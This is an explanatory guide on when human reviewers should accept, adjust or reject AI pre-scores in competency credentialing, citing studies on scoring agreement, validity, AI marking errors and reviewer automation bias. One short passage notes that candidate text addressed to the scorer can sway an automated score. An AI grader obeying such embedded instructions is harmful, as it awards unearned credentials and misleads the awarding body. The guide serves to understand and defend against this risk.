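# Human review of AI pre-scores in competency credentialing: when to accept, adjust or reject an automated score

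## What is an AI pre-score, and where does human review come in?

A competency credential is a certificate, badge or similar award stating that its holder can do a particular job or task to a set standard. An awarding body issues it after reviewing evidence, and the outcome is usually yes or no. Digital Promise (2026), a US nonprofit, runs a platform of single-skill credentials for educators, called micro-credentials. It allows only two results, earned or not earned.

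A ranking orders candidates against one another to fill a limited number of places, so each person's result depends on who else applied, but a credential goes to everyone who meets its standard and no one else. A scoring error in credentialing therefore does the most damage when it changes a pass to a fail or a fail to a pass.

The evidence can be a portfolio of past work, a practical task, a written response to a realistic problem, or a recorded performance such as a lesson. It is often small. For example, Delaware Department of Education's *Micro-credentials FAQ and Glossary* advises candidates to use common document types and keep most videos to two or three minutes. An assessor scores the evidence against a rubric, a written standard that lists criteria and describes the levels for each. Each criterion gets its own score. Digital Promise publishes its rubrics so that candidates know beforehand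 how assessors will judge their work. If a programme uses numbers, it combines the criterion scores and compares the result with a cut score, the lowest score that earns the credential.

An AI pre-score is a score that an AI system proposes for a candidate's work before any person has decided on it.

### From upload to credential

Suppose a trainee care manager uploads a written case and a short video. The rubric has five criteria, each worth 0 to 4 points, and the cut score is 14 out of 20. Software sends the evidence and the rubric to a large language model, an AI system trained on vast amounts of text that generates text in response to instructions. The model returns a score for each criterion and cites the passages that support it. The scores total 15, which is a pass.

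A qualified reviewer then checks the pre-score against the rubric and the work itself. The reviewer can accept the pre-score, adjust one or more criterion scores, or reject the pre-score entirely and send the work to someone who has not seen it. In this case, the passage cited for "plans for risk" describes a colleague's plan, so the reviewer lowers that criterion from 3 to 1. The total falls to 13, and the candidate no longer passes. The awarding body makes the decision, tells the candidate and hears any appeal.

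Most of these steps predate AI. Under Digital Promise's policies, the platform strips names from a submission and the issuing organisation passes it to one or more assessors, who must explain their judgement in written comments whether or not the candidate succeeds. The candidate hears the result within fourteen days and can appeal against a refusal. An AI pre-score comes just before the assessor's judgement, and software that produces one is already on sale. In the product that Questionmark's *AI Scoring with Proven Grading Accuracy and Speed* advertises, the AI suggests a score on each dimension of the rubric, a changed score turns blue to show that a person altered it, and a person must submit the final result. Vocational awarding bodies have also begun to write guidance on AI-assisted marking. NCFE's *Using AI to assist marking and feedback* lets assessors use AI tools but holds them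 fully accountable for the marks, and City & Guilds' *Using AI with confidence* sets requirements for centres that mark with AI assistance.

The fullest public description of the workflow comes from a neighbouring field, in *Use Case 1*, an undated page from the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) about reviewing applications. Experienced reviewers first score sample applications independently, then meet to settle their differences. Developers train the AI on the agreed ratings and tune it until its own ratings align with the reviewers' consensus. The system then scores new applications and highlights the text behind each score. In the page's example, an applicant gets 4 out of 5 for empathy, based on reflections on two years with a refugee programme, and 1 out of 5 for teamwork, because the applicant focused on a personal "hero story" rather than what the team did. Committee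 members "quickly confirm or adjust" these findings.

That teamwork score shows why a reviewer is needed, since a candidate who writes about their own part may still be an excellent colleague. But the AAMC's workflow is for selection, where a committee compares applicants, rather than certification. It has no cut score, and an error lowers an applicant's standing relative to others. Credentialing can use the same division of labour between AI and reviewer, but we don't yet know whether it works as well there.

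### Four ways to combine a person and a machine

In the workflow described so far, the reviewer sees the pre-score and then judges the work. Williamson (2026), in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for England's exams regulator Ofqual, is unenthusiastic about the version in which a person reviews every response this way. It saves no effort, in her assessment, and it brings a risk of uncritical review and of anchoring, the pull of a number already seen on a person's own estimate. (She does see value in it for research, because it yields so much data on where people and machines differ.)

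Under blind marking, a person scores the work without seeing the automated score, and the programme compares the two. A large gap sends the work to another reader. The automated score cannot anchor the first reader, but whoever settles a large gap has to weigh a human judgement against a machine's output. An early example is the Graduate Management Admission Test, which adopted the essay-scoring engine e-rater in 1999 and became the first large-scale test to use automated essay scoring, according to *An Evaluation of IntelliMetric Essay Scoring System* (Rudner, Garcia and Welch, 2005), a report from the test's owner. Previously, two people scored each essay, and a third was called in if their scores differed by more than one point. Once the owner had an acceptable scoring model for an essay question, e-rater replaced one of the two.

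AI can also serve only as a check on human marks. A discrepancy between the engine's score and the human reader's triggers a second human reading, and the reported score uses only the human readings. *E-rater as a Quality Control on Human Scores* (Monaghan and Bridgeman, 2005) describes a test of this idea at ETS, the company that developed e-rater, using scores from 5,950 people who had taken the writing section of the Graduate Record Examinations twice. The test compared how well different ways of scoring one sitting predicted the person's score from the other, which was based on at least four human readings. A single human reader per essay came within half a point for 72.9% of people. Adding the e-rater check, which triggered a second reading about 15% of the time, raised that to 75.5%, close to the 76.6% for two human readers. Averaging in the engine's own score gave 77.7%. The gains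 are small and ETS had an interest in the result, but the scores being predicted came only from human readers, which is not true of most such comparisons.

Finally, AI can mark alone, with people monitoring the statistics at most. Williamson notes that this needs the strongest evidence, and that Ofqual's rules do not allow it for the qualifications it regulates.

### What the agreement figures measure

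Whichever arrangement a programme picks, it will usually defend its automated scorer by showing how closely the scorer's results match those of trained people. Exact agreement is the share of scripts that get the same score from both. Adjacent agreement is the share on which the two scores differ by at most one point.

Both figures are easy to read but also easy to inflate, because neither corrects for chance, as *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) cautions. On the management test, for example, about 87% of candidates scored 3, 4 or 5 on a scale of 0 to 6. When Rudner and colleagues drew scores at random from the overall distribution, the draws were still within a point of the human score for 71 to 74% of essays according to their table, or 54 to 57% according to their text. The engine they were evaluating was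 within a point for 96 to 98% of essays, which is plainly better than chance, but by much less than the raw figure suggests.

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) does correct for chance. It also penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-point gap costs four times as much as a one-point gap. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) gives the usual formula:

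$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum w_{ij} O_{ij}}{\sum w_{ij} E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(N-1)^2}$$

Here *i* and *j* are the human and automated scores, *O* is the observed share of scripts with each pair of scores, *E* is the share expected if the two sets of scores were unrelated, and *N* is the number of score levels. *Cost-efficient generative AI summarization for scalable automated essay scoring in educational assessment* (2026) explains that a value of 1 means perfect agreement, a value near 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means systematic disagreement. Researchers commonly treat values above 0.80 as strong agreement.

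Take ten invented scripts scored from 1 to 6, with a cut score of 4, and two scoring engines.

| Script | Human score | Engine A | Engine B | Credential decision from Engine A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | correct fail |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | correct fail |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | correct fail |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | false pass |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 | false pass |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | correct fail |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 4 | false fail |
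| 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 | correct pass |
| 9 | 5 | 5 | 6 | correct pass |
| 10 | 6 | 6 | 6 | correct pass |

Each engine matches the human score on seven scripts and misses by one point on three, so both have 70% exact agreement and 100% adjacent agreement. For QWK, a one-point gap has a weight of 1/25, so three such gaps in ten scripts give an observed disagreement of 0.3 × 1/25 = 0.012. Pairing every human score with every Engine A score gives an expected disagreement of 0.18, so Engine A's QWK is 1 − 0.012/0.18, or 0.93. Engine B's expected disagreement is 0.196, which gives a QWK of 0.94.

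The two engines do equally well on all three statistics. Yet if the human scores are right, Engine A gives the credential to two people below the standard (false passes) and refuses it to one of the four who met it (a false fail), while Engine B gets all ten decisions right. The engines differ only in where on the scale their errors fell, which none of the three statistics captures. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) lists a related weakness among the known limits of QWK, which is that its penalty is fixed and need not reflect what the levels of a rubric mean. QWK penalizes a slip from 4 to 3 exactly as much as a slip from 6 to 5, though only one of them changes whether the candidate passes. To know how its scorer performs, a certifying body has to count false passes and false fails directly, and look most closely at scripts within a point or so of the cut.

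Published QWK values for language models also vary widely. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, gathered 65 studies and found values from 0.00 to 0.97. They declined to compute an average because some studies reported only their best result and others a range or a mean. Most of the studies used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, which newer models have since overtaken, so the low end probably understates how well current systems agree with human raters. The bigger problem for credentialing is that only four of the 50 studies that clearly described their participants involved postgraduates or other adults, and only seven of the 65 used essays meant to test knowledge of a subject. Using these figures to support a professional or vocational credential therefore requires a lot of extrapolation.

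### Why agreement is not validity

Validity concerns whether a score supports the conclusion people draw from it, here that the candidate is competent. Agreement with human marks is part of the evidence for validity, but there are several ways a score can match human marks without supporting that conclusion.

Human marks contain errors, so an engine tuned to match one marker perfectly also reproduces that marker's mistakes. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, starts from classical test theory, which treats each mark as a true score plus some error, and derives the highest QWK that an ideal scorer could reach against such marks. Even an engine that always found the true score would disagree with the markers whenever they erred. Uto also shows that agreement between two human markers, which researchers often take as the upper limit, can understate the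 real one. This makes sense because two error-prone markers will tend to differ more than one error-prone marker and a perfect one. A programme that stops improving its engine once it reaches the level of agreement between human markers may therefore be stopping too early.

An engine can also produce the right score for the wrong reasons. Williamson points out that developers can raise agreement with human raters by letting the length of a response count, even though the test isn't meant to measure length. This works only while candidates keep writing as they did before. *AI-generated Essays* (2024) tested e-rater, an engine from an older generation, on essays written by language models. E-rater had agreed well with human raters on essays written by people, but it tended to score the AI-generated essays higher than human raters did, because the raters noticed thin content beneath the almost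 faultless English. A testing programme could not have predicted this from the earlier agreement figures.

The passages cited beside a pre-score do not prove that the score is right. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025) reports that little is known about how closely the reasoning of automated scorers matches that of human raters. The reasoning steps that a language model prints also may not be the process that produced its answer. A reviewer should therefore treat a cited passage as a place to look for evidence when checking the score.

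Even perfect agreement between raters would not show that a score measures something important. Two human raters' scores on the management test's essays correlated at about 0.83. But across 277 studies that Rudner and colleagues summarise, the essay score averaged 0.18 as a predictor of suitability for graduate management study, compared with 0.32 for the verbal section and 0.33 for the quantitative section. That was an admissions test, and a well-designed practical task should be much closer to the competence it certifies. How close it is depends on the task and the rubric, not on how well raters agree.

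Williamson reports a view from the measurement literature that automated scores and human marks could be interchangeable if the case for the human marks were complete and the automated scores matched them almost perfectly. The scholars who proposed this thought the conditions very unlikely to hold. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2024), in *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, list the other evidence a programme should gather. Experts should review scored work at every level of the scale and examine how the system handles odd submissions, such as off-topic or copied text. The programme should test whether the same response gets the same score on another day, compare human and automated scores for different groups of candidates, and check how the scores relate to other measures. They ask for more evidence for generative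 AI than for older engines because a general-purpose model given a rubric in its instructions was not built to predict human ratings or to measure chosen features of the work.

### A credentialing organisation that kept AI out

Doubts like these led the credentialing organisation Digital Promise to avoid AI scoring altogether. In its post *Can AI Be Leveraged to Support Competency-Based Assessments?* (22 September 2023), it stated that no micro-credential developed with it or on its framework used AI, and that this was "by design". It argued that language models lacked subject expertise, did not understand the candidate's situation, and handled submissions mixing text, audio, video and images badly. It added that models could carry over bias from their training data, and it considered bias easier to correct in people. It also saw assessment as a chance to give feedback and encouragement,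 and wanted a person to give them.

Of these reasons, the one about mixed evidence has weakened the most, because researchers now have models grade photographed or scanned handwriting criterion by criterion, and Questionmark is advertising audio and video scoring as a coming feature. The preference for feedback from a person does not depend on what models can do, so better models do not weaken it. The post was also less absolute than its phrase "by design" suggests, since it called a combination of AI's efficiency and human expertise the likely best practice.

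Digital Promise still requires human judgement. The policies it updated in May 2026, in force since 1 July, define every assessor as "a person" with subject expertise or evidence of the required skills, so an AI system cannot be the assessor. But the policies do not mention AI. They do not state the 2023 exclusion as a rule, and they do not expressly forbid a human assessor from looking at a pre-score first.

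## In what ways do automated scores go wrong?

The evidence on automated scoring errors comes mostly from school and university marking, though one study was based on a professional competency framework. We can therefore only guess how often these errors occur in credentialing, but the kinds of error are better established.

### Scores bunch towards the middle

OpRaise, a project led by the University of Cambridge, tested AI marking on 761 psychology assignments from Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham universities, all of which staff had already marked for the students' degrees. *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. In March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each marked the assignments out of 100 without seeing any marked examples. The researchers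 used a fifth of the assignments to choose the best prompt (the written instructions) for each model, then tested that prompt on the other 608.

The project's public report, ai@cam's *AI in University Assessment*, gives the headline result. The AI mark fell in the same degree class as the human mark for 35% to 63% of assignments, depending on the university. The size and direction of the error depended heavily on how good the human marker thought the work was:

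| Human mark | Average error of the AI mark |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
| 50–59 | +2.9 |
| 60–64 | −1.7 |
| 65–69 | −3.9 |
| 70 and above | −11.9 |

The AI marks were closer together than the human marks, a pattern called compression. When human markers put two assignments ten points apart, the AI marks differed by only about 2.5 to 3 points on average.

Because human marks contain error, even a perfect scorer would raise some of the lowest marks, which went to unlucky candidates, and its marks would spread out less than human marks do. But in the most extreme case, Gemini at Cambridge, the standard deviation of the AI marks was only 46% of that of the human marks. A perfect scorer would produce that result only if error made up nearly four-fifths of the variance in the human marks, which is far more than published studies of psychology marking suggest.

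In credentialing, the harm depends on the cut score. In the OpRaise figures, assignments below 50 gained almost twelve points on average, so a cut score of 50 would pass a good deal of weak work. A cut score of 70 would instead produce false fails.

Telling the three models to avoid bunching their marks improved none of them. Averaging their marks did no better than using the best model at each university, because all three erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with 19% if their errors had been independent. A second AI model's agreement with a pre-score is therefore weak evidence that the pre-score is right. Adding a constant to every mark did help. For Claude, adding 3.9 points cut the average error from 7.4 points to 6.7. But stretching the marks to match the spread of human marks pushed the average error back up, because it also magnified the individual mistakes.

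### Harsh in one place, lenient in another

Claude Opus 4.6 marked the Cambridge assignments 4.2 points too low on average, but it marked too high on exams in Saudi Arabia. AlGhamdi (2026), in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, had it grade handwritten computer graphics exams answered in a mix of Arabic and English. On 20 papers, its totals averaged 0.68 marks out of 20 above those of the lecturer, who had marked without seeing the AI's grades.

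That figure probably makes the AI look more accurate than it was, because AlGhamdi re-examined the larger disagreements and revised some marks on both sides before calculating it. On 15 other papers, where no marks were changed, the AI was 1.18 marks too high in one run and 1.37 too high in another a week later. The two runs agreed closely, so scoring the work twice would not have revealed the error. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) also reports a study that found AI marks too generous, the opposite of the OpRaise average.

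The same model can evidently err in different directions. Differences in the mix of strong and weak students explained little of the variation between universities. The average error was about three points larger at Manchester Metropolitan than at Cambridge, and Corsi and colleagues attribute only about an eighth of that gap to the mix of grades and the rest to less accurate marking within the same grade bands. They conclude that an institution needs evidence from its own assessments, and new evidence whenever the model changes. The same should hold for awarding bodies, whose tasks differ from one another at least as much as psychology essays do.

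A total can also hide errors that differ by criterion. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on nearly 40,000 essays. The best was Llama 3.1 70B, an older model from Meta. On essays by learners of English, with each criterion scored from 1 to 5, Llama was given only the names of the criteria. It scored cohesion 0.12 points below the human raters but grammar 1.04 points below. On another set of essays, it scored language 0.50 points below the raters and content 0.18 above. The study left out models such as GPT-5 and Claude, so the errors of current products may differ in size. Kucia and colleagues suggest that human raters make allowances for learners, whereas a model given no information about the writer may apply a native speaker's standard.

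The grammar error is easy to find because it is so consistent. For Llama, five essays with human scores were enough to detect it. Detecting any average error on content took at least 95 essays, and in one condition 6,508 were not enough. The content scores were often wrong, by about 0.7 points on average, but some were too high and others too low, so the errors largely cancelled out. A certifying body that double-marks only a few essays may therefore correct grammar scores that are too strict and wrongly conclude that its content scores are sound.

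### Polish and keywords in place of substance

Human markers reward length, as automated scorers are often suspected of doing. In a set of essays by US school pupils, Kucia and colleagues found that word count had a correlation of 0.71 with the human score and only 0.47 with Llama's. Among the learners of English, the order reversed, with 0.18 for human raters and 0.33 for Llama. In the OpRaise data, length and density of information predicted human and AI marks about equally well.

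The case against AI scorers is stronger on style. Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each assignment, such as range of vocabulary, sentence structure and writing errors. The combined AI mark was reliably related to 20 of them and the human mark to five. Complex sentences went with higher AI marks but had no detectable relationship with human marks. The features and the university together explained 32% to 37% of the variation in each model's marks and 11% in human marks. These correlations don't prove that style caused the higher marks, but they give a reviewer good reason to be wary of a high score on a well-written submission with little content.

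Specialist vocabulary can have a similar effect. Two questions in the Saudi exam asked how greyscale images control the look of a surface. Claude gave credit for answers that used words like "smooth", "rough" and "map" without explaining the mechanism, and AlGhamdi overrode five such scores in three of the 20 papers. Two other questions asked students to respond to a friend's misleading advice about screens. The AI tended to reward correct definitions of technical terms even when the answer never dealt with the advice. Its agreement with the lecturer on those two questions was poor, with weighted kappas of 0.26 and 0.15.

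The equivalent in a credentialing portfolio would be a candidate who names every step of a safeguarding procedure but gives no evidence of having followed it.

### Differences between groups of candidates

There is limited evidence on whether AI scorers treat some groups of candidates differently from others. Corsi and colleagues cite work from 2024 and 2025 in which AI scores varied with the writer's gender, race and first language. Models can infer these characteristics from the text, and the bias was strongest when they inferred them correctly. Removing names from submissions, as Digital Promise's platform does, may therefore not prevent this bias.

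However, AlGhamdi describes a 2024 study of 2,288 medical students' answers, mostly in French and English, in which language was only weakly related to the grade. Those answers were short and factual, which leaves less room for style to affect the score.

Scores can also differ between groups without the scorer inferring anything about who the writer is. Style varies with language background and schooling, so a scorer that rewards style will shift marks between groups even if they know the subject equally well. Strictness about grammar would similarly lower second-language speakers' scores. To test for this, a programme should compare the AI score with a careful human score on the same work and check whether the gap differs by group. Comparing only the groups' average AI scores would mix up bias with real differences in performance.

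### AI graders and AI-written work

The study closest to credentialing, *Leveraging AI for Competency Assessments* (Orfanos and Kopoin, 2026), uses the eight competencies that the Society of Actuaries sets for its profession, but it contains no candidates' work. Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT o3 turned two long case studies into 144 short assessment tasks. Six AI graders, two from each model, then scored the quality of the tasks out of 25, with no human graders.

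Orfanos and Kopoin report that the graders favoured tasks written by their own model family, which they call in-group bias. On average, graders gave 19.19 points to tasks from their own family and 17.77 to the rest, though nothing on the tasks named the model that wrote them. If the same bias applied to candidates' work, someone who drafted a submission with the model that later scored it would have an unfair advantage.

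But the gap may simply reflect the scores of tasks written by ChatGPT, which were the lowest. The panel had two Claude graders and two Gemini graders, so every ChatGPT task counted as another family's. The paper's averages imply that the panel gave these tasks about 16.1 points. Since the average for all tasks from other families was 17.77, the Claude and Gemini graders must have given each other's tasks about 19.4 points, slightly more than they gave their own. Without human scores, we can't tell whether the ChatGPT tasks were worse or whether both families of graders marked them down for their style.

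Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, found no scoring advantage for answers from the grader's own model family when two newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, graded exam answers written by both. The test included only one model per family, so it could not rule out this bias in general.

The actuarial study's other warning is more convincing. Orfanos and Kopoin told half of the graders to keep their severity and the spread of their scores within set standards. One of these, a ChatGPT grader, produced totals in repeating patterns such as 23, 19, 13. Its scores barely correlated with the other graders' scores, yet it did well on a standard index of how sharply a grader separates strong work from weak. A reviewer who saw a single total of 19 would have had no reason to doubt it, because the pattern appears only across many scores.

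### Unreadable, missing or misleading input

Sometimes the automated scorer misreads the evidence. In one of the Saudi papers, a student circled the right option in a multiple-choice question, then crossed it out and circled a wrong one. The AI credited the crossed-out answer, although it read the same kind of correction properly elsewhere on that paper. On a drawing question, another student joined two points that should have stayed separate and wrote a private note beside the drawing. The AI gave the note a lot of weight and awarded full marks.

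Text in a submission that addresses the scorer can influence an automated score, whether the candidate wrote it deliberately or copied it in with other material. This can happen because a language model receives the programme's instructions and the candidate's work together and may not keep the two apart.

Published accuracy figures mostly exclude cases of missing evidence. Kucia and colleagues removed 300 entries that had no text before they began, and Corsi and colleagues dropped an assignment for which a model had returned no mark. Completely blank submissions seem easy to score. Lin's blank answer sheet scored zero in all 432 gradings. A video without sound or a portfolio with a missing attachment is harder, because the model can still produce a plausible score from what remains. A low score on one criterion might then reflect either weak work or a failed upload.

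Automated scoring also has one-off failures with no visible cause. Lin had models grade the official answers to exam questions, and in three of 288 gradings a model gave an answer zero but gave the same answer full marks on the other two attempts.

### Why an answer key changes the result

Lin's main experiment gives a much more favourable picture of automated scoring than the OpRaise study does. It used 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, wrote six sets of answers and then graded all of them three times. Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, while differences between the judges explained 0.2%. More expensive models gave much the same scores.

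To find out why, Lin removed parts of the scoring standard for 12 of the questions and measured reliability, here the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than between judges. Reliability was 0.880 with the full standard and 0.888 without the criteria and level descriptions but with the official answer. When Lin removed the official answer as well, reliability fell to 0.628 and scores rose by about 7% of full marks.

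A grader with an answer key only has to compare two texts, but without one it must first work out the correct answer, which makes grading about as hard as answering. The results for individual questions fit this explanation. Without the key, the graders still separated good answers from bad on a mathematics question and a civics question that they could solve themselves. On questions they could check only against the key, the spread of scores fell to about a third of what it had been with it.

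Many tasks that call for judgement have no official answer. Two very different care plans can be excellent, and a rubric that requires an "effective" plan leaves the grader to decide what counts as effective. In Lin's experiment, the scores of the six models' essays differed by no more than 4% of full marks, whether the judges had a 26-level rubric or no guidance. The essays may really have been that similar, or the judges may have been unable to tell them apart. In the OpRaise study, giving the models a university's full rubric improved none of them and increased Gemini's average error by 1.3 points. A rubric without an answer key seems to help an AI scorer much less than the title of Lin's paper might suggest.

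An important limit of Lin's result is that no human marked the answers. The judges were largely interchangeable and scored official answers and blank sheets correctly, but this does not show that they scored everything in between correctly. The OpRaise models also agreed closely with one another while sharing the same errors.

A single credential submission can contain both kinds of task. A pre-score for how well a care worker responded to a distressed resident deserves more suspicion than one for whether they recorded the correct dose, because only the question about the dose has a definite answer.

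### Accurate comments beside wrong scores

In the Saudi exam, both scores and comments varied with the type of question. AlGhamdi, the only coder, judged whether each AI comment correctly explained why a student had lost marks.

| Question type | Scores identical to the lecturer's | Accurate comments where students lost marks |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 99% | 92% |
| Short written answer | 65% | 93% |
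| Drawing | 55% | 27% |
| Analysis | 62% | 99% |
| Evaluation | 59% | 100% |

On the evaluation questions, every comment about lost marks was accurate, yet about two in five scores differed from the lecturer's. A comment can identify a real weakness while the score deducts too much or too little for it. A reviewer who accepts a score because the comment is true has not checked whether the deduction is the right size.

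The comment may also leave out what affected the score. A language model generates its output in order, so an explanation that follows the score can't have influenced it. An explanation that comes first can affect the score, but so can features of the submission that it never mentions. Corsi and colleagues found the link between complex sentences and higher AI marks only by analysing hundreds of assignments. A programme could test whether a cited passage mattered by removing it and scoring the work again. A changed score would show that the passage had an effect, but not that it was the right evidence for the criterion.

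Reviewers can't judge an automated score by how well its comments are written, either. 张 (2026) reports in *AI与人*, a Chinese news report on the OpRaise project, that AI comments were typically three to eight times as long as human ones. When the researchers cut them to the same length, staff and students could hardly tell the two apart.

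## How well do reviewers correct wrong scores?

A reviewer who can't rely on an AI's comments has to go back to the candidate's work, and can still leave a wrong score standing or replace a correct score with a wrong one. Suppose the AI gives a trainee care manager 3 points for "plans for risk" when the work deserves 1. A reviewer who approves the 3 has missed an error. If the next candidate gets a correct 3 and the reviewer cuts it to 1, the reviewer has created an error, and a candidate who met the standard may lose the credential as a result.

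Reviewers can also change a correct score to a wrong one. If most pre-scores are correct, they have more opportunities to make this error than to fix a wrong score. The risk is easy to overlook because human review is meant to catch the machine's mistakes.

### Deference, anchoring and distrust

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other available evidence contradicts it. Ersozlu, Ledger and colleagues (2026) distinguish two forms of it in *AI-augmented judgement in teacher performance assessment*. In an error of commission, the person acts on a wrong suggestion, for example by approving a score of 3 although the cited passage describes a colleague's plan rather than the candidate's. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. For example, a reviewer may never look for a consent form if the AI's output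 doesn't mention that it is missing.

People who have seen a number tend to move away from it but stop too soon. This anchoring happens no matter who or what supplied the number. A reviewer who sees a 3 on work that deserves a 1, spots the borrowed plan and settles on 2 has checked the work and corrected the score, but it is still a point too high.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to discount advice because it comes from a machine, particularly after seeing the machine make a mistake. A reviewer who has caught two bad pre-scores may start overruling good ones.

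These tendencies call for different remedies. Warning reviewers that the AI is often wrong might reduce automation bias, but it could increase aversion and would probably do little about anchoring. Rubber-stamping, or approving pre-scores without a check that could have changed them, can come from deferring to the AI or from a lack of time.

### An experiment with 1,339 teachers

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether professionals correct a plainly wrong score. They showed each of 1,339 teachers from Greek day schools one student exercise in the teacher's own subject. The exercise had five parts, and a list showed which were correct. Someone had already given the work 5 out of 10.

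That 5 was always either too low or too high. In the harsh version, four of the five parts were correct, so the fair score was 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so the fair score was 2. Goulas and colleagues also randomly assigned teachers to be told that either a colleague or an AI grading system had given the 5. Each teacher then entered the score they thought the work deserved.

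The paper measured the distance between the teacher's score and the fair one, which it calls the grading fairness gap. Teachers who kept the 5 had a gap of 3 in either version, and those who corrected it fully had a gap of 0.

| Suggested 5/10 | Fair score | Average gap, colleague's score | Average gap, AI's score | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
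| Too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

The gap was 22% larger when a harsh score carried the AI label, after adjusting for the teachers' subject, county, age, experience and other characteristics. The raw averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%.

The label made no detectable difference for lenient scores, but it may still have mattered, because the confidence interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh scores. An analysis of both versions together provides better evidence for an asymmetry, since the label's effect differed significantly between them.

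The label explains only a small part of the error that remained. Even when teachers thought that a colleague had given the harsh score, they corrected on average just over half of the three-point error. They corrected only a little over a third of the lenient error. These averages don't show whether some teachers corrected the score fully while others kept the 5, or whether most corrected it partly. Either way, much of the error remained, even though finding the fair score took only a little counting.

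The paper's summary that teachers "corrected lenient mistakes equally well" is therefore easy to misread, because it only compares the two labels, and teachers did not do especially well under either. A lenient error near the cut score can lead to a false pass, and the experiment gives no reason to think that reviewers will reliably catch it.

### Who deferred, and why

The effect of the AI label on harsh scores was concentrated in certain groups. It was 0.46 points for teachers under 51, 0.44 for those with a postgraduate degree, 0.49 for those who rated their own technological skills highly and 0.53 for humanities teachers. It was close to zero for older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those less confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues caution that some of the confidence intervals overlap, so the differences between groups are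 tentative. Still, an awarding body shouldn't assume that assessors who are comfortable with technology will be its most sceptical reviewers.

General scepticism about AI also did not stop the teachers from leaving more of an automated error in place. Their average willingness to let AI grade was −1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5.

To find out why, Goulas and colleagues asked the teachers to rate the initial grader's ability, intentions, fairness and responsibility, as well as their own understanding of the reasons for the mark. They then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the label's effect each rating explained. For harsh scores, perceived ability explained about 73% of the effect and perceived responsibility about 47%. The shares add up to more than 100% because the ratings overlap and the researchers estimated each share separately.

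In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou explains this by suggesting that people take strictness in an AI as a sign of competence. That may be right, but the analysis supports it only weakly. The teachers rated the grader after entering their scores, so someone who kept the 5 might have rated the grader's ability highly to justify the choice. The paper also contradicts itself. It attributes the harsh result to the AI label raising perceived ability, but reports elsewhere that teachers rated human graders as more able in both versions.

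A smaller discrepancy between the paper and the trial's registration, *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*, concerns the outcome measure. The registered outcome was how close the teachers came to the first grader's score, but the paper reports their distance from the fair score. This probably matters little, because for any score between 5 and the fair score, moving a point away from the first grader's score brings the teacher a point closer to the fair one. The results also held when Goulas and colleagues left out scores that overshot the fair score.

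Applying the findings to credentialing requires more caution. The sample excluded vocational schools, whose teachers do the work most like competency assessment. Each teacher marked one hypothetical exercise, with nothing at stake and the right answer nearly given away. Real portfolios are more ambiguous, and Goulas and colleagues note that ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue could make reviewers rely on the AI either more or less. A three-point error on a ten-point scale is also unusually large. The researchers suggest testing smaller errors and scores near a pass mark, which are the cases that matter most for a credential.

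The experiment also can't measure the effect of seeing a score, because every teacher saw a 5, under one of two labels. Teachers who saw no score might also have given the weak exercise a 3 or 4, out of reluctance to give anyone a 2. Without such a group, we can't tell how much of the remaining error came from anchoring.

Two follow-up trials include a group of teachers who mark without AI. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025), in *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, plan to compare 1,500 teachers who see either no AI score, an AI score alone, or an AI score with a short rationale. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026), in *Teacher Biases and AI*, plan to have 3,000 teachers mark real handwritten work. A third of the teachers will work without AI, and some will use an assistant designed to be too harsh. Neither trial's registration reports results.

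### What happens when some people see no suggestion

Other fields already have experiments with an unassisted group. Of these, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) has the task that looks most like applying a rubric. The researchers hired 410 online workers to label excerpts from community conversations using a codebook, a written list of themes such as "mistrust or skepticism". Some workers saw no suggestions, while others saw labels proposed by a language model, either as text or already highlighted on the screen.

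Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. When they did not see GPT-4's suggested labels, the majority agreed with 40% of them. When they did see them, the majority agreed with 81% to 87%, whether or not the screen said that the suggestions came from AI. The suggestions' influence therefore looks more like anchoring than special respect for AI.

People took longer with the suggestions, at 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 seconds without them, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions. They felt more confident and reported understanding the task better, but they failed the comprehension checks about as often as before.

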